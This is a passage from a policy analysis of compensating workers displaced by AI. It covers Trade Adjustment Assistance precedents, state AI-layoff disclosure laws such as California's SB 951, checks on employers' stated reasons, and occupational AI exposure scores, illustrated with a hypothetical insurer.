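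BMC copied software onto disks in Houston, so its workers eventually qualified under the department's own rule. The department refused a group from Computer Sciences Corporation four times between October 2003 and August 2005, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Former Employees of Computer Sciences Corporation v. United States Secretary of Labor* (2006). It first found that the workers did not produce an article. It then accepted that they produced software, but found that the company had neither moved production abroad nor imported competing software. By the fourth refusal, it had returned to its first finding.

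The U.S. Court of International Trade told the department to explain that conclusion. It had made a similar demand in a case about Electronic Data Systems, where it found that the department had not justified its view of software. In March 2006 the department accepted that software could be an article regardless of how a company delivered it. It certified the Computer Sciences workers two and a half years after they had petitioned.

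A compensation program for AI displacement could face similar disputes over what counts as AI. Suppose one insurer replaces its clerks with a language model, and another replaces its clerks with software that follows fixed rules. Both groups of clerks have suffered the same loss, but only the first lost their jobs to AI. If the second insurer's software also included a small AI feature, officials would have to decide whether that was enough for its clerks to qualify.

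### Relying on the employer's account

The BMC case also showed how little investigation the department sometimes did. The department began by asking the company's senior manager for human resources five questions. When asked what the business did and whether its workers produced an article, she replied with promotional text, from which the department concluded that BMC did not make a product.

The workers asked the department to reconsider, and an investigator called the same manager, who said that BMC did not mass-produce its software or record it on disks, and that no jobs had moved abroad. Ridgway, the judge in the case, found all these statements false, though she could not determine whether the manager had known they were. The department had never contacted the workers, who later gave the court photographs of the packaged software.

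Employers did not pay for TAA benefits, so the department assumed they had no reason to mislead it. Ridgway thought this naive. A company might fear bad publicity about moving jobs abroad, or worry that suppliers would tighten credit terms if they learned the company was in trouble. Some might confuse TAA with unemployment insurance, where claims by former staff can raise an employer's taxes. Others might give the questions to someone who did not know the answers. A federal appeals court had ruled that the department could rely on a credible company statement unless other evidence contradicted it, in which case the department had to investigate further.

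Ridgway counted 45 TAA cases filed between 2002 and 2005 that had reached a decision on the merits. The department eventually certified the workers in 41 of them and won the other four only after at least one further investigation. Most petitioners had no lawyer to tell them whether their case was worth pursuing, so she inferred that workers who never went to court probably had equally good claims.

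That inference is probably too strong, because people with good evidence are more likely to persist even without a lawyer, and many of the cases involved the same disputed question about software. Better evidence comes from a sample of 92 refusals examined in the early 1990s by the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Ridgway reports that GAO found flawed investigations in 65% of them, although only three had led to an appeal in court. A flawed investigation can still reach the right answer, but the sample suggests that poor work was common and that the courts rarely saw it.

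### How much depended on the officials

The approval rate was 65% in the late 1970s, peaked at 81% in 1980, and then fell to below 15%, according to Equitable Growth. The number of workers certified also varied widely. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials Relating to the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (1979) counted just over 425,000 in the four fiscal years from 1975 through 1978. Nearly 700,000 were certified in 1980 alone.

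The economy and the mix of petitions also changed after 1980, so the approval rates do not show how much of the fall was due to stricter officials. The economist Benjamin Hyman found a better comparison in a 2018 study, summarized by Equitable Growth. Some Labor Department investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. If petitions are assigned to investigators effectively at random, workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators should otherwise resemble those whose petitions went to strict ones.

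Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80 petitions out of 100 and a strict one approves 50, and that all the petitions cover the same number of people. For 30% of the workers, the outcome depends on which investigator they get. If the lenient investigator's workers earn an average of $15,000 more over ten years than the strict one's, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the extra approvals must explain the difference. Dividing $15,000 by 0.3 gives an average gain of $50,000 for the workers whose approval depended on the investigator.

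Those figures are invented, but Hyman also estimated a gain of about $50,000. In 20 years of Census Bureau data, he found that workers who retrained through TAA earned that much more over ten years, though they gave up roughly $10,000 in income during the training. They were also more likely to change industries and to move to places with better opportunities. The gains shrank over time, but only in states where the training was short.

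The estimate gives some idea of what a wrongful refusal costs. It comes from borderline petitions, which are also the ones an agency is most likely to get wrong. However, multiplying $50,000 by the number of workers in a refused group would overstate the loss, because many certified workers never enter training.

A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica was much less favorable. It compared TAA participants with other unemployed workers and estimated that the program cost society $53,802 more per participant than it returned. But it followed them for only four years, a period that included the Great Recession, and the participants may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not observe. Hyman's estimate is probably the better guide, because he followed workers for longer and used a method designed to avoid bias from such differences.

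Neither study tested whether the department was right about the cause of the layoffs. Lenient investigators may have approved groups that imports had barely affected, and those workers could still have benefited from the training.

### Delay and coverage

Congress tried to prevent delay by setting deadlines, and the department met the 40-day limit in both software cases. It refused the BMC workers after 28 days and the Computer Sciences workers after 32. The long delays came afterwards, while workers tried to get refusals corrected. The BMC group waited almost a year for certification, and a group from Chevron waited nearly four years.

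A short deadline can therefore make things worse if it encourages officials to deny claims without investigating them. New Jersey's proposed 30-day limit carries some of this risk, although the proposal's presumptions in favor of workers would reduce it.

Workers who won their cases late received no interest, and sometimes the training money had already run out. GAO found that 19 states had stopped offering training to eligible workers at some point between 2001 and 2003 because they lacked funds. One of the BMC petitioners had to empty his retirement account.

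Most people who lost jobs to trade may never have received help from TAA. Equitable Growth cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that growing trade with China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. At 130,000 a year, the program would have covered 910,000 people from 2000 through 2006, fewer than half of the 2 million, even if trade with China had displaced all of them.

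Refusals account for only part of the gap. Ridgway cites press reports that between a third and 40% of petitions were refused in this period. If the refused groups were about the same size as the approved ones, approving every petition would have raised coverage to roughly 200,000 people a year, or 1.4 million over the seven years. Many workers must therefore never have petitioned. Researchers she quotes blame the Labor Department for doing little to tell people the program existed.

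A group petition depends on somebody recognizing why the jobs were lost. Factory workers often know when their employer has moved production abroad, but the people Marlow laid off after losing a client might never learn that the client had gone to a company that uses AI.

### Bills to extend the program

Because TAA was not meant for jobs lost to technology, covering automation would need new legislation. Congress did not adopt Senator Gary Peters's proposal.

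The Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act, which would revive TAA, would not extend it to automation either. The worker eligibility rules in the U.S. House text from March 2026 do not mention AI or automation. The bill's new grounds for certification concern lost exports and shortages of imported supplies.

The bill could still help some people displaced by AI. It would delete the word "importantly," so imports would only need to have contributed to the job loss. It would cover firms whose sales had failed to increase, as well as those whose sales had fallen. Suppose a company with flat sales replaced 100 people with AI while facing slightly more foreign competition. If the competition played even a small part in the decision, all 100 might qualify, although people laid off in the same way by a company without foreign competitors would not.

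Other provisions address TAA's low coverage and weak investigations. A single worker could file a petition for the group. State agencies would have to review every layoff of more than five workers to determine whether trade played a role, and could subpoena information from employers. An AI program would need similar powers, because many workers could not identify the cause of their layoffs themselves.

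### Which tests would carry over to AI

Importers have to declare goods at the border, so an investigator can look up how much glass entered the country without relying on the glassmakers or their customers. There is no equivalent record of AI use. The department faced a similar problem in the software cases, because software could enter the country over a network without passing through customs. It needed information from BMC itself to establish that the company's imports had risen.

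| TAA test | AI equivalent | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A significant number of workers lost their jobs | The same | Payroll records |
| Competing imports rose and the firm's sales fell | The firm lost business to competitors that use AI | Customer surveys, plus the competitors' own records |
| The firm moved the work abroad or bought it from a foreign supplier | The firm transferred the work to an AI system | The employer's contracts, staffing plans and output figures |
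| The firm depended on business from a certified firm | The same, once the first firm has an AI certification | Invoices |

The test for work moved abroad has the closest equivalent in AI displacement. Marlow transferred work from its claims processors to an AI tool, and the company's records would show when. The import test is unsuitable for companies that adopt AI themselves because it requires a fall in sales, which the test for work moved abroad does not.

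The main difference is that a factory that moves abroad usually takes whole jobs with it, while AI may take over parts of many jobs. An investigator would need to compare the amount of work with the number of people doing it. Suppose that before the tool, each Marlow processor could handle 100 claims a week and the company received 7,200. That was enough work for 72 people, but Marlow employed 80. With the tool, 60 people could handle the same number of claims. Overhiring would then explain eight of the 20 layoffs and the tool 12, provided the remaining staff were not working harder.

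TAA might have covered some AI layoffs by accident. If Marlow had bought its tool as an online service from a Canadian company, the processors could have argued that it had acquired competing services from a foreign supplier, an argument they could not have made about a tool from California.

The import test is much harder to adapt, because goods are either imported or not, while companies use AI to very different degrees. If most of Marlow's competitors used AI somewhere in their business, nearly every lost client would have gone to a company that uses it. The investigator would have to show that AI was the reason the competitor could offer a better price or service. The competitor would hold that evidence, but it has no connection with the petition and may not want to reveal how it works, so the agency would probably need the power to demand the evidence.

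The supplier test would be easier to apply. If an agency had provided temporary claims processors to Marlow, invoices would show whether Marlow accounted for 20% of the agency's business. But the temporary workers could qualify only if Marlow's own staff were already certified, so mistakenly refusing to certify Marlow's staff would exclude them too.

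## Collecting and checking employers' stated reasons

To find out why a company cut jobs, an agency usually starts by asking the company. Two American records already collect employers' explanations, but they differ sharply on AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts for which employers cited AI from January to November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded. New York State has asked about automation on its layoff notices since March 2025, and no employer named it as a reason in the first year.

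### Announcements and layoff notices

Challenger is an outplacement firm, which employers hire to help the people they lay off find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts that U.S.-based employers have announced. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 692,510 for the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from the same period of 2025. Cuts attributed to AI rose from 54,694 to 142,393, which raised AI's share of the total from under 5% to 21%.

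Some announced job cuts are planned for years ahead. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that the consumer products makers and insurers now citing AI were tying it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done." His firm's count of job cuts attributed to AI therefore probably includes both jobs AI has already taken over and jobs companies hope it will take over.

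Challenger's count also depends on what employers chose to say. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for legislators, states that AI "was responsible for" 54,836 announced layoffs in 2025. Challenger's figures support only the weaker claim that employers cited AI when they announced those layoffs.

New York's record comes from WARN notices, which larger employers in the state must generally file 90 days before a closure or mass layoff. In March 2025 the state labor department added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation," according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The form asks employers that tick the box to name the technology. By May 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked it. They cited reasons such as economic conditions, a lost contract, bankruptcy, a sale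 or a move. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI, as HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported.

Giella repeated the first-year zero on December 3, 2026, but gave no figure for the months since, so New York's record for much of 2026 is unclear. The two headline numbers therefore cover mostly different periods. A fairer comparison for New York's zero is the 54,836 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in 2025. New York employers announced 7% of the national total in November 2026 and 28% a year earlier. Even 7% of 54,836 would be more than 3,800 jobs, so New York's size alone does not explain the zero.

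Timing and coverage may explain part of it. Employers don't yet have to file notices for jobs they will cut in 2030, and many cuts are too small to require one. Challenger may also count cuts in the state where an employer has its head office rather than where the jobs are. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026.

The question on New York's form is also unclear. The state never amended its WARN statute to match, and according to the National Law Review, employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs. Lawyers also describe the checkbox differently. The National Law Review says it asks whether technology contributed to the layoffs, while Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related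 Layoffs*, call it mandatory and say it asks whether the job losses are "related to" technology. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Senator Cooney's bill S8928, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would write the disclosure into the statute.

Employers also write public announcements and WARN notices for different audiences. Investors, who read the announcements, may welcome talk of AI and are more likely to do so than the workers losing their jobs and the officials who receive WARN notices.

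An employer's honest announcement of AI job cuts can cover losses with very different causes. Suppose Marlow's chief executive had announced that the company was cutting 75 jobs as it moved to AI, and Challenger had added all 75 to its AI total. AI did the work or reduced the need for it in 16 cases (12 of the claims processors and the four people from the software team). Another 51 people lost their jobs for reasons with some other link to AI: the 15 telephone agents whose replacement never worked, the six trainers, and the 30 people whose client left for an AI start-up. The other eight were surplus processors whom Marlow would have let go anyway. The announcement would be right about 89% of the jobs on the loosest reading and 21% on the strictest.

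### California's new notice

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, should produce more detailed information than New York's checkbox. It adds information about AI to the notices that employers already had to file under the state's layoff law, the Cal/WARN Act. Some descriptions of the law are out of date. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), a bill-tracking page, opens with a summary of a much broader early draft, which required 90 days' notice when AI displaced as few as 25 workers, and gives the final text further down.

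That law covers workplaces that have employed at least 75 people at some point in the previous 12 months. They must give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more employees within 30 days, closing, or moving 100 miles or more away. The new requirement applies when AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions" causes such an event "in whole or in substantial part." The employer must then include:

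- the number of layoffs substantially due to AI or automation, with the occupations and work locations;
- the job functions that the technology will automate;
- the type of AI system or other technology;
- the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top.

The state's Employment Development Department must publish a summary of these notices on its website, along with a quarterly summary for the whole state.

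Halden Freight laid off 100 people at once, so it would have to file a notice. If its AI tool removed 30 of the jobs, Halden would probably have to provide the AI details, and it would attribute 30 layoffs to AI rather than all 100. This count is the law's main advantage over a checkbox or a press release. If the tool removed only three jobs, AI would probably not be a substantial part of the layoff, and Halden could leave it out of the notice.

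Marlow's largest cut was 30 people, so it would file nothing unless several of its cuts fell within the same 30 days. The law would also not cover many layoffs that companies make to pay for AI. The Assembly committee cites a report that Oracle laid off 30,000 people to fund AI infrastructure. The extra questions would not apply if AI did not replace or automate those workers' own positions. Layoffs made in expectation of AI are more likely to be covered, because employers must list functions that "will be automated."

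SB 951 should apply from January 1, 2027. The signed text sets no start date, and California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year unless they specify otherwise, as the law firm Wiley explains in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026), a fiscal analysis of an earlier version, gave the same date, though the department had raised concerns about the computer changes it would need to make by then. Giella gives July 2027, which may be a confusion with SB 947, a different bill about automated decisions at work that the Wiley article says starts on July 1, 2027.

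Enforcement looks weak. The law leaves Cal/WARN's penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay, plus a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. It is less clear whether these penalties apply to an employer that files on time but leaves out AI. The state's Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's books and records, but SB 951 does not require anyone to check what employers report.

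Earlier versions of the bill would have made checking easier. The April version required employers to name the AI system's developer or seller and to justify adopting the system, according to the law firm Ogletree. Under the final version, employers do not have to include either in the notice, or give the date the system went into use.

### How California changed its causal test

The bill's authors moved between three of the tests of causation in five months.

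| Version | When layoffs required notice | Causal test for layoffs | Causal test for ending hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 draft | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less | "in whole or primarily" | "directly and primarily due to" |
| June 22 version | 50 workers in 30 days | "in whole" | "in whole" |
| Amendments for the July 1 hearing | Cal/WARN thresholds | "in whole or in substantial part" | "in whole or in substantial part" |
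| Law signed September 30 | Cal/WARN thresholds | "in whole or in substantial part" | "in whole or in part," for a state report only |

In April the bill required AI to be the main cause of job losses, but by June it required AI to be the sole cause. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, objected that sole causation was "nearly impossible to establish" and noted that none of New York's 160 notices had attributed job losses solely to AI. The New York result was stronger than the group suggested, at least on the National Law Review's description, because employers there could tick the box even if automation had only contributed.

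A business group argued that the bill's test was unworkable, and the Assembly committee agreed that no layoff was ever likely to be due to AI alone. In response, the committee proposed adding "or in substantial part." The bill's author, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, accepted the change, which made the test cover more layoffs.

Earlier versions of the bill would have made employers notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation. Legislators later removed that duty, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show. The bill still defines "technological cessation in hiring," now in looser wording, as permanently ending hiring or contracting for an occupation or position because of the employer's use of AI or automation, "in whole or in part." The definition applies even if the people already in that occupation keep their jobs and total employment does not fall.

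The definition now matters only for a report on AI and hiring that the department must give the Legislature by January 1, 2028. The section containing the definition expires a year later. It does not require employers to report anything, so the 12 positions that Marlow left unfilled would not appear in California's figures.

### Connecticut, New York and Congress

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, took effect that October. Besides regulating how employers use AI in hiring, it requires WARN notices to address whether job cuts are connected to AI deployment or other technological changes, according to Giella. "Connected" is a loose standard that might cover Marlow's trainers, since their department closed to pay for computing. The law is too new to show whether employers will answer more openly than they did in New York.

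New York's legislature has since passed a more ambitious bill, the AI Labor Information Act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), as the bill is formally titled, covers publicly traded companies and firms with more than 50 people that do business in the state. By March 1 each year, they would have to estimate how many employees had lost their jobs or some of their hours "due in full or in part" to the use of AI. They would also have to estimate how many people they had hired or given more hours because of AI, and how many previously filled positions they had decided not to fill.

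This would cover much more than a layoff notice does. Marlow would report its cuts to processors and software staff, however small, as well as its 12 unfilled positions. But the "in part" test is met if AI contributed at all, so a compensation program with a stricter test could not use the totals as they are. Marlow might reasonably count all 20 processors, including the eight it did not need anyway. It might also be unsure whether to count the telephone agents, since it never deployed the voice system.

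State Senator George Borrello objected that employers cannot know whether AI caused a change, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). His objection is too broad, since Marlow's managers knew why they reorganized the software team. But it is fair in the case of the 30 people who lost their jobs when a client left, because Marlow may never have learned how the client's new supplier worked.

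The state would publish only combined figures by sector, region and size of business. These could help an agency decide which industries to investigate, but a worker could not use them to prove a claim. A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day, which the labor commissioner would have to reduce or waive if the company corrected the failure within 90 days.

Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by late August, when its sponsors held an event urging her to do so (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Lawmakers were still pressing her in early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). The law firm Seyfarth (2026) noted that decisions on bills from the 2026 session might not come until the end of December, so this one may still be undecided.

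The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would compile the reports for the public. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the three, said it would also produce data on hiring and retraining. A national rule could at least mean that employers in every state answer the same question, but it would not make their answers more reliable, and GovAI's doubts about attributing layoffs to AI apply here too.

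### How common AI washing is

AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs made mainly for other reasons, would inflate Challenger's count. The most direct evidence of it comes from a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, as summarized by the Assembly committee. The survey found that 55% of companies expected layoffs in 2026, and 44% of those companies gave AI as a top driver, or about 24% of the whole sample. It also found that 59% had emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders."

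The 59% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a manager can emphasize a reason that is true, and hiring managers may not know why executives ordered a layoff. The survey also counted companies or managers, while Challenger counts jobs, so it would be wrong to subtract 59% from Challenger's 142,393 and treat the remaining 58,000 as genuine. A more useful survey would ask how many of the jobs the company would have cut even without AI.

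Individual statements have similar gaps. Jack Dorsey cut 40% of the staff at his payments company, Block, in February 2026. He wrote that the business was strong and profits were growing, and he credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams." If he was right about the business, weak demand was not the cause. But a company can remove layers of management without AI, and even a company with rising profits can discover that it hired too many people. Readers cannot work out from his statement how many of the jobs AI replaced.

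Employers may also underreport AI's role in layoffs. Amazon said its 16,000 layoffs in January 2026 were meant to speed up decisions, and it did not select technology as a reason on its New York notices. But a coalition of California unions lists Amazon among the companies that announced AI-related cuts in 2025. People outside Amazon cannot tell from these statements which account is right.

Some cuts are too small to appear in any official record. The New York State Nurses Association blamed AI when Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). A union has its own reasons to blame AI, so its account needs checking as well. A cut of 12 would be far below California's notice threshold of 50, so there would be no notice to prompt a check.

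Disclosure laws can discourage employers from citing AI as a reason for layoffs. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group complained that early versions of SB 951 imposed duties on AI layoffs that did not apply to other layoffs of the same size. The final law dropped most of those duties, but an employer that blames AI still has to answer more questions and put a conspicuous label on its notice. Employers' incentives would change again if compensation depended on that label.

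The number of jobs AI has replaced could therefore be higher or lower than Challenger's figure. Some of the 142,393 cuts probably had little to do with AI, and the figure omits cuts that AI did cause if the employer gave another reason or made no announcement. Measuring either error would require comparing what employers said with records of what their AI systems did.

### An investigator's checklist

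An investigator at Marlow would find it easiest to begin with the date each system went into daily use, which may be long after the company bought it. If the processors began using the claims tool in April 2025 and Marlow laid off 20 of them in July, the tool could have caused the layoffs by doing some of their work. If Marlow had laid them off in February, the tool could have caused the layoffs only because managers expected to use it. The voice system never went into use, so the telephone agents' claim depends entirely on what managers expected in January 2026.

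Task logs can show how much work the tool took over. Without it, a Marlow processor handled 100 claims in a 40-hour week, or one every 24 minutes. The 60 processors who stayed had to average 20 minutes per claim to handle the company's 7,200 claims a week. If the logs confirm that the tool saved four minutes per claim, it saved 480 hours a week, equal to 12 full-time jobs. If they show that it saved only two minutes, the tool accounts for six of the 20 layoffs and earlier overhiring accounts for eight. The investigator would have to find another explanation for the remaining six, such as unpaid overtime or less careful work.

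Output after the layoff is a check on the logs. If Marlow still settles 7,200 claims a week, with no growing backlog and no rise in errors or overtime, the remaining staff and the tool have probably absorbed the work. The telephone records would instead show longer waits. That would confirm that AI did not replace the agents, but it would not explain why Marlow dismissed them.

The investigator should also check job advertisements, agency invoices and payments to overseas contractors, which would show whether Marlow had replaced its processors with lower-paid workers. If it had hired 12 processors in another country by September, the tool would be a poor explanation for the July layoffs. Rehiring is harder to interpret for the telephone agents. Hiring new agents after the trials failed in the summer would fit an honest mistake, but if Marlow advertised the same jobs at lower pay in February,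 weeks after the dismissals, the voice system would look like an excuse.

Board papers and budgets from before the decision can show what managers were trying to achieve. At Marlow, a staffing plan from before the tool arrived might confirm that eight of the processors were already surplus. A business case for the voice system, with a signed contract and a launch date, would support the agents' claim. The papers on the training department would show that managers chose to spend the money on computing, and the legal test would then determine whether the trainers qualified.

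These papers are not neutral, since executives may want to impress directors with AI as much as they want to impress investors. Managers may also write them with regulators in mind. In its advice on the April draft, Ogletree suggested that employers review how they document decisions to adopt AI. The best evidence comes from papers that predate the layoff and contain figures an investigator can compare with the logs.

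None of this would help much with the 30 people who lost their jobs when the insurer left, because the start-up holds the evidence about them. For everyone else, an agency with only 30 or 40 days could start with deployment dates, output and rehiring, which it can check fairly quickly. It could then examine task logs and board papers in the cases that were still unclear.

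## Using occupational exposure scores to presume eligibility

An agency can examine task logs and board papers when a company lays off 100 people, but it is unlikely to do so when an accounting firm lets one bookkeeper go, even if AI caused both layoffs. Under some proposals, the agency would skip the investigation and presume that AI displaced anyone laid off from an occupation or industry on an official list. This is called presumptive eligibility. An agency would probably use exposure scores as the starting point for the list. These scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI to do.

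### Lists of occupations and sectors

The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed a list of this kind in 2019 as part of a plan to extend Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to automation. An independent board would publish a yearly list of occupations at risk. It would also certify which occupations were losing jobs unusually fast, and whether automation was significantly to blame. People laid off from a listed occupation could apply individually, and local officials would decide their claims under federal guidelines. The foundation reasoned that trade tends to affect whole firms, while software may displace one or two bookkeepers at each of many firms, so group petitions would miss most of these workers. The board would still have to attribute job losses to automation, but only once for each occupation.

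A second New Jersey bill, S1840, would use sectors instead. The New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Responsible AI Advancement and Workforce Protection Act* (2026) would have the state labor department publish a list of sectors at risk of AI-driven displacement and update it at least quarterly. The department would give "workers displaced by AI" 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits "based on the list." The bill does not explain how to choose the sectors. It is also unclear whether everyone laid off from a listed sector would qualify, or whether they would still have to show that AI displaced them.

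Companies that run large AI computing facilities in the state would provide part of the money by paying 5% of their revenue from AI operations there. That is closer to Kaldor's scheme than the state's other bill, A5316, is. But employers with 100 or more staff would also pay according to how many of their layoffs were attributable to AI, so the department would still have to decide which layoffs to attribute to it.

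Equitable Growth suggests making workers in high-risk occupations or industries automatically eligible once they lose their jobs, unless the government decides to help all displaced workers equally. It argues that officials running Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) spent too much effort excluding ineligible workers and too little enrolling eligible ones, and that a program for AI should err toward including too many people. TAA's long delays support the case for deciding eligibility quickly, but they don't show that a list of occupations would identify the right people.

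The choice between listing sectors and listing occupations would matter a great deal at Marlow. If the state listed insurance services, it would cover all 75 people Marlow laid off, including the six trainers. If it instead listed claims processors, telephone agents and programmers, it would cover 38 of the 45 people who lost their jobs for reasons other than a client leaving. That would include the eight surplus processors and the 15 agents whose replacement never worked, but not the software team's coordinator.

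A list would help the 30 because any of them in a listed occupation would qualify without an investigator having to find out how the client's new supplier worked.

### How researchers build the scores

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the scores that most later research builds on. They started from O\*NET, a U.S. Labor Department database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, then a new language model, gave the tasks one of three main labels:

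- E0, no exposure: a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality of the work.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone could cut the time by at least half without lowering the quality.
- E2, exposure with extra software: the model alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks labeled E1 plus half the share labeled E2. O\*NET's core tasks count twice as much as its supplemental ones. Here is the calculation for a claims processor at Marlow, with invented tasks and labels.

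| Task | Weight | Label | Points | Weight × points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft decision letters | 2 | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Enter details from claim forms | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Check claims against policy terms | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Telephone claimants about missing documents | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write monthly summaries | 1 | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inspect damaged items | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | | 5 |

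Dividing 5 by 10 gives a score of 0.5. The score would be 0.3 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.7 if they counted in full. Weighting tasks by time can change the score just as much. If processors spent half their day on the telephone and divided the rest equally among the other five tasks, the score would fall to 0.3.

None of these numbers is the share of processors who will lose their jobs. Half the job counts as exposed, but Marlow's tool saved only a sixth of the time spent on each claim.

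An older index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans uses abilities instead of tasks. It rates how relevant AI is to each human ability, such as understanding written text, then averages the ratings for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities the occupation needs most. Suppose a job needs written comprehension (AI relevance 0.8, weight 5), speaking (0.6, weight 3) and manual dexterity (0.1, weight 2). Its score is (4 + 1.8 + 0.2) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

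More recent measures use records of what people do with AI. Anthropic published one in March 2026 based on its own model, Claude. A task counts only if Eloundou's team rated it as feasible and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks where Claude assists them get half. Computer programmers scored highest, with 75% of their work covered, and data entry keyers scored 67%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero. Microsoft researchers have similarly matched conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to the activities that make up each occupation.

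*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents the newest index. Seven openly available models rated nearly 19,000 tasks. The index keeps the 2023 formula but updates the assumed technology to an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. In the main version, the models read relevant news and research before rating each task. The paper gives one set of scores based only on the models' ratings and another adjusted toward observed use of Claude.

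### How far the indices agree

The indices are mostly consistent about which jobs involve desk work, but much less consistent about which desk jobs are most exposed. A program would need to know which are most exposed to draw up its list of occupations presumed eligible.

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the Felten index and a measure of exposure to language models, where 1 would mean that the two moved together perfectly. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts). It found correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between its scores and the Eloundou scores. Excluding physical tasks lowered the correlations to between 0.38 and 0.43.

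Mouchel and colleagues found a similar weakness in the 2023 scores. Among the tasks that Eloundou's team had rated as feasible, they tested whether those with observed Claude use scored higher than those without. In random pairs with one task from each group, and with ties counted as half, the task with observed use scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. With the newer ratings, the figure was 64% to 67%.

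Scores for some occupations changed a lot. Court reporters scored 0.96 in 2023 but 0.21 in the version adjusted toward Claude use. The score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to almost zero, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. A laid-off court reporter would almost certainly qualify under the 2023 index but not under the adjusted one.

An occupation's exposure score depends on who or what applies the rubric, as well as on the rubric itself. In the 2023 study, humans and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. They would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each put only about 15% of tasks in that category. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues in which three later models applied the 2023 rubric and their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed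 most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. But three models using the rubric in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gave average occupation scores of 29, 29 and 33 out of 100, so a different rubric can produce much more consistent results.

The half-credit for E2 tasks has an even larger effect. Mouchel and colleagues varied the amount of credit and counted the American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 each time.

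| Credit for tasks needing extra software | 2023 scores | New scores, models only | New scores, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The researchers point out that data can't settle how much credit to give, because that depends on how far unbuilt software should count as exposure today. An agency could avoid part of the problem by listing the top fifth of occupations instead of every occupation that scores above 0.5, since the indices differ less in how they rank occupations than in the scores they give. But the ranking also depends on the credit, since the correlation between the 2023 ranking and the adjusted 2026 ranking is 0.92 with half credit and 0.54 with none.

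### What the scores predict

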